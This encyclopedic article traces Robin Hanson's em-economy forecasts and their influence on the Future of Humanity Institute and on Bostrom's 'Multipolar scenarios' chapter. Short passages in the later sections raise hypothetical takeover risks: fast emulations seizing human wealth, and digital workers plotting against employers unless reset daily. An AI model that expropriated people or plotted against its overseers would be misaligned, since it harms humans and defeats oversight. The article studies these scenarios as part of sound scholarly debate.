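# Robin Hanson's influence on Nick Bostrom's multipolar scenarios and on the Future of Humanity Institute

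## Hanson, the Future of Humanity Institute and brain emulation

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written about the social effects of future technology since the late 1980s. Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Both have long studied what happens to society once machines can do whatever human minds can do. Hanson's best-known forecast assumes whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working software model of it. He calls these emulations "ems" and expects a competitive economy full of them. Bostrom made that forecast the starting point of a chapter on "multipolar scenarios" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

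A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the paper that introduced the term to 2006. In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several powerful agencies compete after advanced machine intelligence arrives, and none rules.

### Hanson's post at Oxford

The economist Robin Hanson took master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science and worked for nine years on artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext at Lockheed and NASA before earning a doctorate in social science. He also pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

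FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that gift paid for a few people for three years, the journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede who was particularly interested in brain emulation. The institute at first worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, then turned to catastrophic risks and, from about 2011, to artificial intelligence. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024.

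Hanson and Bostrom had appeared in print together by October 1998, when the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* ran a critical discussion of the "singularity". This was the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that greater-than-human intelligence would change the world too deeply for anyone to foresee what follows. Hanson's curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists him as the discussion's editor and one of the discussants. Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, also contributed. Hanson had already published "If Uploads Come First" in the same magazine in 1994, when "uploading" was the usual word for emulation. That was eleven years before FHI opened, so he cannot have got the subject from there.

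The speakers' biographies for the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* list Hanson as an associate professor at George Mason and a research associate at FHI. The biography on George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* says he was a research associate at the institute "until that closed in 2024". The date he started is less certain. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls Hanson a research associate when describing events of November 2006, but he was writing eighteen years later and may have used a title that Hanson acquired afterwards.

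The post was probably an affiliation rather than a job. Hanson put it next to his professorship at the top of his curriculum vitae but left it out of the list of positions underneath, which has him at George Mason continuously from 1999. Sandberg recalls that in its early years FHI could pay only three researchers besides its director. The institute gave other people the same title over the years, and a later FHI progress report lists Katja Grace and Allan Dafoe among its research associates.

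The blog Overcoming Bias was the most visible joint project of Hanson and FHI, though Hanson largely ran it and FHI lent its name and some of its people. It opened in November 2006 as a group blog about correcting the errors in one's own thinking. Sandberg counts its launch as FHI outreach, while Rice, in a timeline, credits Hanson with starting it and adds that FHI seems to have supported it at first. An early list of contributors includes Bostrom, Sandberg and other Oxford philosophers, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. According to the blog's *About* page, none of the organisations listed as supporters had paid the contributors to blog, and most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 2009 Yudkowsky left for a sister site, LessWrong, and Hanson made Overcoming Bias his own blog.

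Hanson lived and taught on another continent, but he also exchanged ideas with FHI researchers regularly in other ways. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković included a chapter by Hanson on social collapse in their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom and Julian Savulescu included another chapter by him in *Human Enhancement* (2009). FHI held a seminar and a public talk on Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in 2016. In 2019 Hanson was a co-author with Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, also of FHI, on a paper about the long-term future of civilisation. That same year he and two physicists published a comment on a paper about extraterrestrial life by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković.

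### How an emulation would work

FHI's main contribution to the subject is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that examines what building a brain emulation would take. Most people who cite it call it the Roadmap, after its subtitle. It divides the task into scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning is the first step, and the most likely method destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and photograph each piece under a microscope. The thinnest axons (the fibres that carry signals out of a nerve cell) can measure 50 nanometres or less, so the images would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres. In 2008 only electron microscopes could resolve the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, but they reveal little about the tissue's chemistry.

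Translation turns the images into a model. Software would have to correct distortions, fill in lost slices, trace each cell from one slice to the next, identify its type, find its synapses and estimate each synapse's strength. The result would be a very large inventory of parts. The builders would then add equations from computational neuroscience that describe how each kind of part changes over time.

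Finally, a computer applies those equations to the whole inventory repeatedly, in time steps of a millisecond or less. The emulated brain also needs something to sense and something to move, so the program includes a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to add little to the total computation. They estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would need.

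An ordinary simulation reproduces some properties of a system, whereas an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, reproduces all the relevant ones, part for part. For example, software that lets a new computer run programs written for an old one copies what the old processor and memory did with the stored bits and ignores the electronics underneath. Emulating a brain is attractive because the builders need not know how it produces thought, as long as they know what its parts are and how each part responds to its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is indispensable, since without it nobody could tell which data matter or check whether the result is right.

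### The 2008 Roadmap

The Roadmap grew out of a workshop that FHI held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom thank Hanson as one of the thirteen participants. They say emulation interested them partly because it had a definite goal and steps that one could list, whereas in their view in 2008, nobody had a clear measure of how far artificial intelligence was from success.

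How hard those steps are depends on how much detail the copy must keep. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, a workshop participant. The scale runs from a model made of large functional modules, as in classic artificial intelligence, at level 1 to one that tracks quantum interactions between molecules at level 11. Higher-numbered levels require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. Nobody knows how to write the modules of level 1, and level 10 relies on familiar physics but involves far too many molecules to simulate. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

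For each level, "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" multiplies the number of parts by the data or calculations each part requires. At level 5, for example, it divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments and allows 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. It then extends existing price trends to find the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much computing power.

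| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
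| 8 | Also proteins and the states of their complexes | 100,000,000 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The two columns of years differ so much because processing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Over many powers of ten, that gap adds up to decades. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 19 years on the slower trend and 11 on the faster. Emulating a mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human one, would bring them forward by the same amount. Memory was less of a constraint, since on the paper's trend $1 million would buy enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019.

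Sandberg and Bostrom called these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", and some of the figures are inconsistent. The factors given for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, a difference of four to six years on their own trends. The supercomputer dates also look optimistic. The 2008 date for level 3 is based on Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that an appendix lists at about $100 million, a hundred times the budget in the column's heading. These problems don't change their broad conclusion that, if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades sooner.

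The estimates are now best read as a record of what careful people expected in 2008. Several of the estimated years have passed, but the estimates concerned hardware and did not predict that an emulation would exist by then. Hardware was the easiest part of the problem to forecast because computers improve whether or not anyone wants to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the tasks specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes of tissue and inferring a synapse's function from its image, were the hardest to forecast because they had few researchers and weak commercial backing.

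*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also lists the assumptions on which emulation depends. A computer must be able to calculate brain activity, or any part it cannot calculate must make no difference to behaviour. The smallest parts of the model must be understood well enough to imitate, and a buildable machine must be able to run the result. It must be enough to simulate the brain and some of the body. The paper describes a further assumption, that everything mental depends on the physical, as convenient but not strictly necessary.

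The riskiest assumption behind whole brain emulation is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This is the assumption that there is a level between atoms and the whole brain below which a simplified account of the details gives the same behaviour above. Computers have such a level, since a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons do. In turbulent fluids, by contrast, nobody can predict the large-scale motion without simulating the small eddies as well. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect. They proposed testing this by emulating small nervous systems at several levels of detail and seeing where the behaviour starts to go wrong.

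The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was the obvious first organism to emulate. Biologists had published a complete map of its nervous system in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of its cells' electrical behavior, partly because the cells are so small. The worm shows that an emulation requires much more than a wiring diagram. The Roadmap's milestones run from organisms of this kind through insects or snails, mice and larger mammals to humans.

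Clow (2010), an outside reader, judged the work a serious and reasonably well-informed study in *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*. He emphasized how speculative the technology was, a point also made in the roadmap.

### Where the engineering stops and the economics starts

Very little of Hanson's economics went into the Roadmap, although he attended the workshop. The organisers kept social and economic consequences off the agenda, along with questions about consciousness and personal identity, because they thought such discussions would go better once people understood the brain better. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Hanson's articles in their introduction, where they write that the "economic impact of copyable brains could be immense" and that even an improbable event of that size deserves study. They cite him again on when large investors might enter the field. They use his work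 to explain why emulation matters and where funding might come from, but not to make the estimates in the table.

The Roadmap ranks criteria for successful brain emulation, starting with a list of the brain's parts. Higher levels include an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species and then one that behaves like a particular individual. Above these is a "social role-fit emulation", which can do everything some normally human job requires. The Roadmap sets this level aside, along with those for consciousness and personal identity, and deals mainly with the lower ones. Hanson's forecast starts at exactly the level of the social role-fit emulation. He assumes that emulations can do human jobs and that their owners can copy them, and asks what happens to wages, population and cities.

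Because of this division of labour, an error on one side need not affect the other. If the Roadmap's dates are wrong by fifty years, Hanson's reasoning about an em economy is no weaker, but it would apply later. If scale separation failed, however, there would be no ems to reason about. The Roadmap, for its part, does not support any particular view of who would own emulations, or whether one power or many would control them.

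The authors do observe that extra funding can buy more scanners or computers faster than it can produce an understanding of neurons, which may affect how emulation arrives. If investors wait until scientists have solved the basic problems, their money will go into scaling up demonstrations that already work. They may not invest at all unless they expect to own what they develop.

### After 2008

FHI continued to publish on emulation as a sideline. Sandberg lists his 2013 chapter on its feasibility, a 2013 article with Peter Eckersley, "Is brain emulation dangerous?", and a 2014 article on its ethics. He also includes Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which he describes as exploring the implications of emulation under standard economic and sociological assumptions. It is the only book on the list, and Hanson was an associate whose salary came from elsewhere. FHI relied heavily on him for work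 on the social side of emulation.

Bostrom's interest was more philosophical. In a 2006 paper, he asked what happens to conscious experience when a computer runs the same mind twice, and concluded that the answer depends on how the copies are implemented. He later wrote with Carl Shulman about how humans might share a society with large numbers of digital minds. Copying is central to this work, as it is to Hanson's, but Bostrom writes more about what the copies experience and what others owe them than about what they earn.

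Sandberg, who had helped to start the field, wrote in 2024 that "many of the blue-sky visions of 2007 are now practical reality", by which he meant the tools, not a finished emulation. In his account, microscope builders, computational neuroscientists and researchers in connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) have made significant advances since 2007, and a still small community is increasingly working on how to turn scanned tissue into models that run. In 2023, FHI and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, held a new workshop in Oxford, where many of the 2007 participants reviewed progress alongside newcomers. A group at Carboncopies is substantially revising the roadmap because it considers the original out of date after developments since 2008.

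## Hanson's forecast of a competitive emulation economy

Raising and training a skilled worker takes two decades or more. With emulation, a firm could train one worker and then make a million copies, all ready to start the same day. Hanson worked out the consequences in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and has kept the core of the argument ever since.

### Why wages would fall

His example is an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with none of her possessions and live on its own earnings. She agrees if she thinks such a life would be better than none. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware, provided its wages would cover the repayments.

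Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, and copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest that some capable em will accept. Most ems could refuse to take part without changing the result, as long as the willing ones are too numerous to agree to keep wages up, because factories can build hardware for their copies as fast as investors will pay for it. The lower limit on the wage is the cost of running an em, mainly hardware, energy and cooling. This is a Malthusian condition, in which the population grows until the typical income is just enough for survival and replacement. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson points out that most humans before the industrial era lived this way, as have almost all animals.

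Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 contract lawyers earn $160,000 a year each, an em lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, including loan repayments, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. The first copy brings in $150,000 a year more than it costs, so investors order more. The wage falls to $80,000 at 4,000 lawyers, $40,000 at 16,000, $20,000 at 64,000, and $10,000 at 256,000, when copying stops. By then, a human who needs $30,000 a year to live on has left the trade. Clients spend $2.56 billion a year on contract law, up from $160 million, and get 256 times as much of it. Nearly all of that money goes to whoever supplies the ems' computers, power, space and loans. If a tenth of the $2.56 billion is profit and interest, the 1,000 displaced lawyers each receive $256,000 a year, more than they used to earn, if they own all the capital in equal shares, and nothing if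 they own none of it.

Hanson expects humanity's total wealth to rise but wages to stop supporting people, so that how well anyone does depends on what they own. In 1994 he advised readers to move their savings into mutual funds and real estate. He thought governments would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to ban copying, since without a world government some country would develop uploads anyway. He also thought delay would increase inequality, because cheaper computers would give the first few uploads a bigger head start over later ones.

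Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without any such collapse in wages. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explains that when machines take over one task, they usually make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. This effect requires plenty of tasks that machines do badly, but an em could do almost anything its human original could. The exception would be work for rich customers who insist on being served by a real human.

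### How fast output would grow

Hanson put this into a standard growth model in a 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ, where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. As long as such machines are too expensive to build, steady growth is

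g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Once intelligent machines are worth building, the supply of labour depends on computer prices and no longer on human births. The weight α moves from h to p, and the formula becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson's cautious values were α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years (p is about 35%). With these values, the first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years, and the second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months. Wages fall along with computer prices, halving every two years, while the income of anyone who owns a fixed share of the capital grows as fast as output. If some jobs stay exclusively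 human, with a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

His better-known and far more extreme estimate comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of steady exponential growth. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier period.

| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
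|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column divides 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each speed-up. Only the bottom two rows compare one economy with another, so the forecast extrapolates from two events. No known law requires a third to be of similar size.

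The starting point of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because the world economy has been doubling about every 15 years. Hanson's curve settles at a doubling time of 6.3 years only after a slow transition with an estimated midpoint of 2020. In the 2008 article, he started from the observed 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and concluded that output would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

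The choice of curve matters even more. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred curve, but it implies a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. When he refitted both using only data up to 1900, his preferred curve predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century and the sum predicted 35-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the early data are also thin. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, raises a more basic doubt, that the record might reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate modes.

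Hanson has been fairly open about this. In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode. For *The Age of Em* he combined the pattern with an estimate of how quickly today's factories and machines could reproduce themselves, and settled on a doubling time of one month. The history gives some reason to take another large jump seriously, but very little reason to expect the economy to double in weeks rather than years.

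### What kind of people the ems would be

*The Age of Em* assumes markets with little regulation and describes one area of em life after another. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

Investors would fund copies of the people most likely to repay their loans, meaning capable people who work hard for little pay and still value being alive. Natural selection normally takes many generations to change human values, but copying passes on a whole personality exactly and as fast as money allows. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. Their members would be as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state, and might work 12 hours a day by their own sense of time. He suggested in 2008 that if docile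 minds proved the most productive, there might be trillions of copies of a very few docile people.

"Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over, would do most of the work. Using a spur would cut costs by a factor of two or three, since nobody has to pay for its rest and leisure, but whatever it learns on the job would be lost. Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as something they will not remember rather than as a death. In 1994 he compared the experience to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and argued that selection would favour minds that feel this way.

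He also thinks most of these lives would be worth living. Ems would be poor, with pay that barely covers their running costs, but they need not feel hunger, pain or illness. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and could retire cheaply by running slowly. Many would exist only because an earlier copy had judged such a life worth having. That judgment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the process selects people who approve of such lives, and the argument does not apply if ems cannot veto their own copying.

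The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, attacked this part of the book on Econlib, asking why owners would not threaten ems with pain to make them work. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that it motivates such workers badly. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, but that Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and still built the bomb. Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. This weakens the motive for enslaving ems but does not protect those who are enslaved anyway, so his optimism depends heavily on ems' legal rights.

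### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson had already applied the same idea of selection to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He thanked Bostrom and Sandberg for their comments on it, seven years before FHI opened. In the paper's model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds outwards. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever gets there first. Some colonists might settle down and enjoy what they have, but their descendants fall behind. After enough generations, the frontier contains only lineages that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

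A colony that waits longer before launching can send more seeds but loses time. If it launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it leaves N/A successors on average. The winning strategy maximises the distance covered per generation divided by the time each generation takes, while keeping N/A at 1 or more. At the frontier N/A is exactly 1, because a lineage with more successors than it needed could have pulled ahead by launching sooner or flying farther. A colony there that launches 1,000 seeds therefore loses 999 of them on average, and uses all its growth to keep up with its competitors.

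Despite the paper's title, the model predicts that colonists would leave large regions of resources unused behind the frontier, because stragglers would hurry to catch up and would not stop for slow projects.

The argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, an FHI paper, points out that colonists who cross very long distances in one step would go through few generations, which leaves more room for other strategies. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) discusses how big an advantage colonists who care only about expansion would have over those who also create happy lives. If the advantage is small, selection could still leave much of the universe to the second group. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

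### Objections to the em forecast

Caplan called the growth estimate the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that even if a machine could copy itself in weeks, zoning rules, scarce materials and any task that ems did badly would hold the economy back, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. A more sympathetic review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but it also names regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions and concludes that high confidence is unwarranted. Caplan's obstacles are a stronger objection to a doubling time of one month than to Hanson's 1998 figure of 18 months.

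Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their property. Hanson hopes ems would leave humans alone for the same reasons that people today do not rob retirees. Everyone relies on the same laws and financial institutions, and many people have personal ties to retirees. But ems typically run about a thousand times faster than humans, so one human year contains many em generations. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would be about 40% a year. In a reply published by Econlib (2016), Hanson said that "a reasonable hope" had never meant "don't worry", and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which might last only a year or two. This concedes most of Caplan's point, because Hanson forecasts that humans will retire rich but gives no assurance that they will stay rich.

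Caplan also objects that much of the book infers how ems would behave from how humans behave, even though, by Hanson's own reasoning, selection would pick a tiny and very unusual group of humans. The stronger the selection, the less one can infer about ems from ordinary human behaviour.

### If other AI comes first

The forecast assumes that emulations arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson assumed this in 1994 because he thought designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever attempt. He later asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time. He reported in a talk on *The Age of Em* that they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level, with no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

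Some critics accepted that ems might come first but expected them to build ordinary AI within hours. Hanson answered in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, another Overcoming Bias post. He estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI was about three centuries away, or twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway there, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months at one a month, which fast ems would experience as ten centuries or more. Ems could not finish the job at once by running a million copies of the best researcher, each a million times faster than a human. That would cost as much as running a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. Research progress also seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would achieve only ten times as much.

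These replies concern how long the em era would last. They do not show that it would begin first, and the evidence on that question has turned against Hanson. AI has advanced far faster since 2016 than his informal survey implied. By contrast, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives expert estimates of the mid-2040s at the earliest for emulating a human brain, usually for only a few seconds of activity. It estimates that each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to about five times human speed. Even at the lowest cost and the highest speed, that is about $4,000 for each hour the em experiences. Almost any human would be cheaper to hire, so Hanson's wage mechanism could not start.

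In 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk Again* on Overcoming Bias. He still expected the economy to start doubling every few months or faster within the next few centuries. But he no longer tied this change to ems. In the passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he names them as one possible form of the AI responsible, alongside more alien ones. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Cognitive Revolution, he compared ems with large language models and discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years.

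Much of Hanson's economic analysis would still apply if ordinary AI came before emulations. The predicted fall in wages requires only workers that firms can copy cheaply, and his 1998 growth model treats uploads as just one kind of intelligent machine. But the clans, the spurs and the argument that most of these lives would be worth living depend on the workers having human minds.

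## What Bostrom's multipolar chapter takes from Hanson

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about a single machine superintelligence that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to set up a singleton. Chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios" (pages 159–184), is about what happens if nobody gets that far ahead. Bostrom included it because competition might arise whether or not anyone planned it, and because some people hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, which might solve the control problem (making a superintelligence do what its makers intend).

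Predicting what a singleton would do requires guessing its values. Competitors limit one another's choices, so economics, game theory and evolutionary theory give some idea of the result even if nobody knows what the competitors want. The work of an economist like Hanson therefore matters more in this chapter than in the chapters on a single AI.

### The credit on page 160

Bostrom starts with a lightly regulated economy with secure property rights, in which cheap digital minds become available fairly quickly. He writes that this type of model is "most closely associated with the American economist Robin Hanson" and credits Hanson with "pioneering work on the subject". The main text of the chapter does not mention Hanson again.

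In the first endnote (page 286), Bostrom explains that he chose the model because standard economic theory can analyse it most easily, not because he thought it the most likely or desirable case. Hanson presents the em economy as a forecast, but Bostrom uses it as an exercise. He also extends it beyond emulations to any other kind of AI, and discusses emulations first only because they are the easiest to imagine.

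### Wages, capital and pensions

In "Of horses and men" (pages 160–166), wages fall to the cost of running a machine, as they do in Hanson's forecast. Bostrom compares workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. It has since recovered to just under 10 million because richer Americans ride for pleasure. Bostrom thinks very rich people might likewise pay extra for human service, an exception Hanson also allows.

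The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, disagrees that machines will replace human workers. *Superintelligence 17*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, quotes him as expecting smart machines always to complement workers. A doctor, for example, might become more of a therapist and motivational coach. Bostrom answers that a machine can complement a worker for a long time and still replace that worker later, as happened to horses.

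Unlike horses, people own capital. About 30% of the world's income goes to the owners of capital and 70% to workers. If AI counts as capital and can do all the work, the owners' share rises to nearly 100% of a much larger total. Hanson had also concluded in 1994 that people would have to live on what they own. But many people own nothing, and Bostrom notes that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report debts greater than their assets.

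People can also vote for redistribution. In note 8 (page 287), Bostrom calculates that paying all 7 billion people a pension of $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion a year, ten times the world's output when he wrote. Output grew about nineteenfold in the twentieth century. After two more centuries at that pace, it would be 361 (19 × 19) times as large, and the pensions would cost about 3% of it.

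The growth data in this calculation come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Bostrom cites Hanson only at the end of the note, after adding that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise to superintelligence, could produce the same growth much sooner. At the rate Bostrom derives from Hanson's figures on page 2, a doubling every two weeks, output would grow 361-fold in about four months.

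In the main text, Bostrom makes the stronger claim that a single country could support everyone on Earth with no larger a share of its income than many countries now spend on foreign aid. His calculation does not show this, because few countries give even 1% of their income in aid, and a country with a quarter of the world's output would have to spend about 11% to pay for all the pensions. The claim holds only if output grows much more than 361-fold, so it depends on the kind of explosive growth for which he cites Hanson.

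### Population and the clan model

The pension calculation also assumes a constant population, an assumption Bostrom then drops. He considers humanity's present escape from the Malthusian condition temporary, because human instincts have not caught up with modern life. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to a sperm or egg bank, but few people do. Groups that favour large families, such as the Hutterites, are growing fast, and over many generations selection would bring back subsistence incomes. Digital minds could bring them back much sooner, since a population of programs could double within minutes until it filled all the available hardware.

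Bostrom had made almost all of this argument ten years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), including the sperm banks and the Hutterites. He wrote there that unlimited copying would drive incomes down, and added a note referring readers to Hanson's 1994 article for the economics of uploading. The matching passage in the book has no such note, so the only acknowledgement is the general one on page 160. The earlier paper also explains that the pension scheme would soon go bankrupt if uploads could copy themselves without limit and each copy received a guaranteed income. Even expansion into space at the speed of light would not help, because resources would grow roughly with the square of time while the population grew exponentially.

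Private property might protect some people, and Bostrom uses a simple model to show how. Clans, which may be families, closed communities or whole states, start with different amounts of property and choose their own policies:

- Some spend what they have. Their members become poor and must live by their labour or die.
- Some invest but reproduce without limit. They grow until their members are so poor that deaths nearly match births, and after that they grow only as fast as their property does.
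- Some keep their numbers growing more slowly than their capital, so their members get richer.

Suppose every clan's capital grows by 5% a year. If a clan's population grows by 3% a year, wealth per member doubles in about 36 years. If it grows by 7%, wealth per member halves in about the same time. Redistributing wealth from careful clans to fast-growing ones would spread the poverty, and in the extreme case everyone would end up equally poor.

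Even careful human clans might fall behind. An investor who is rich and highly skilled can earn more than one who is only rich, so machines that own property would probably get better returns than humans. Their share of the economy would then approach 100%, although human wealth could still grow in absolute terms. This assumes that property stays safe. In note 15, Bostrom credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, with pointing out how long it would have to stay safe. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than human life, it would go through 50,000 years of politics in fifty human years. A 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each of those 50,000 years would leave humans less than a 1% chance of avoiding one. Caplan raised much the same objection to Hanson's book in 2016.

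Bostrom cites nobody for the clan model, and his clans differ from Hanson's, which each consist of copies of one person. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's post for the following week, tried to apply the model to copies. One suggested giving each lineage one vote and one basic income to share. Another asked how much a copy must change before it has a right to leave, and what would stop a lineage from killing or abusing its own members. A clan can limit its numbers only if someone settles such questions and enforces the answers.

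### Short lives and willing workers

"Life in an algorithmic economy" (pages 166–176) starts with humans who live on meagre savings or state payments. They might not work at all, because working could make them poorer. In note 16, Bostrom imagines a human who can earn one cent an hour but burns two cents' worth of extra food in each hour of work.

Bostrom then describes how an employer could copy a rested, well-trained digital worker, or emulation, each morning and erase the copy when it got tired. A shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, while someone writing a book would need continuous memory. The best workers would serve as templates for millions of copies a day. Frequent resets would also stop workers in sensitive jobs from plotting against their employers.

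Hanson describes the same arrangement in *The Age of Em*, but that book came out two years after *Superintelligence*. Note 21 offers better evidence of his influence. In it, Bostrom suggests that an emulation might mind losing a day no more than a partygoer minds forgetting the night before. Hanson had made the same comparison in a 1994 article. Bostrom doesn't cite him here, although he had cited the article in 2004. He may also have picked up the comparison from Shulman. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) repeats it and cites Hanson. That paper also describes copying a worker at peak performance and deleting the copy after a short task, so it is hard to tell whether Bostrom had Hanson or Shulman in mind.

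Bostrom doubts that it would matter much whether these workers were employees or slaves. In a Malthusian economy, both would get only their upkeep. If a law raised wages, investors could copy workers who would happily give the extra money back, whom Bostrom calls "voluntary slaves". He assumes that by then people have learned how to shape a digital mind's motives. Hanson's forecast requires only that some capable people accept low pay and agree to more copies of themselves.

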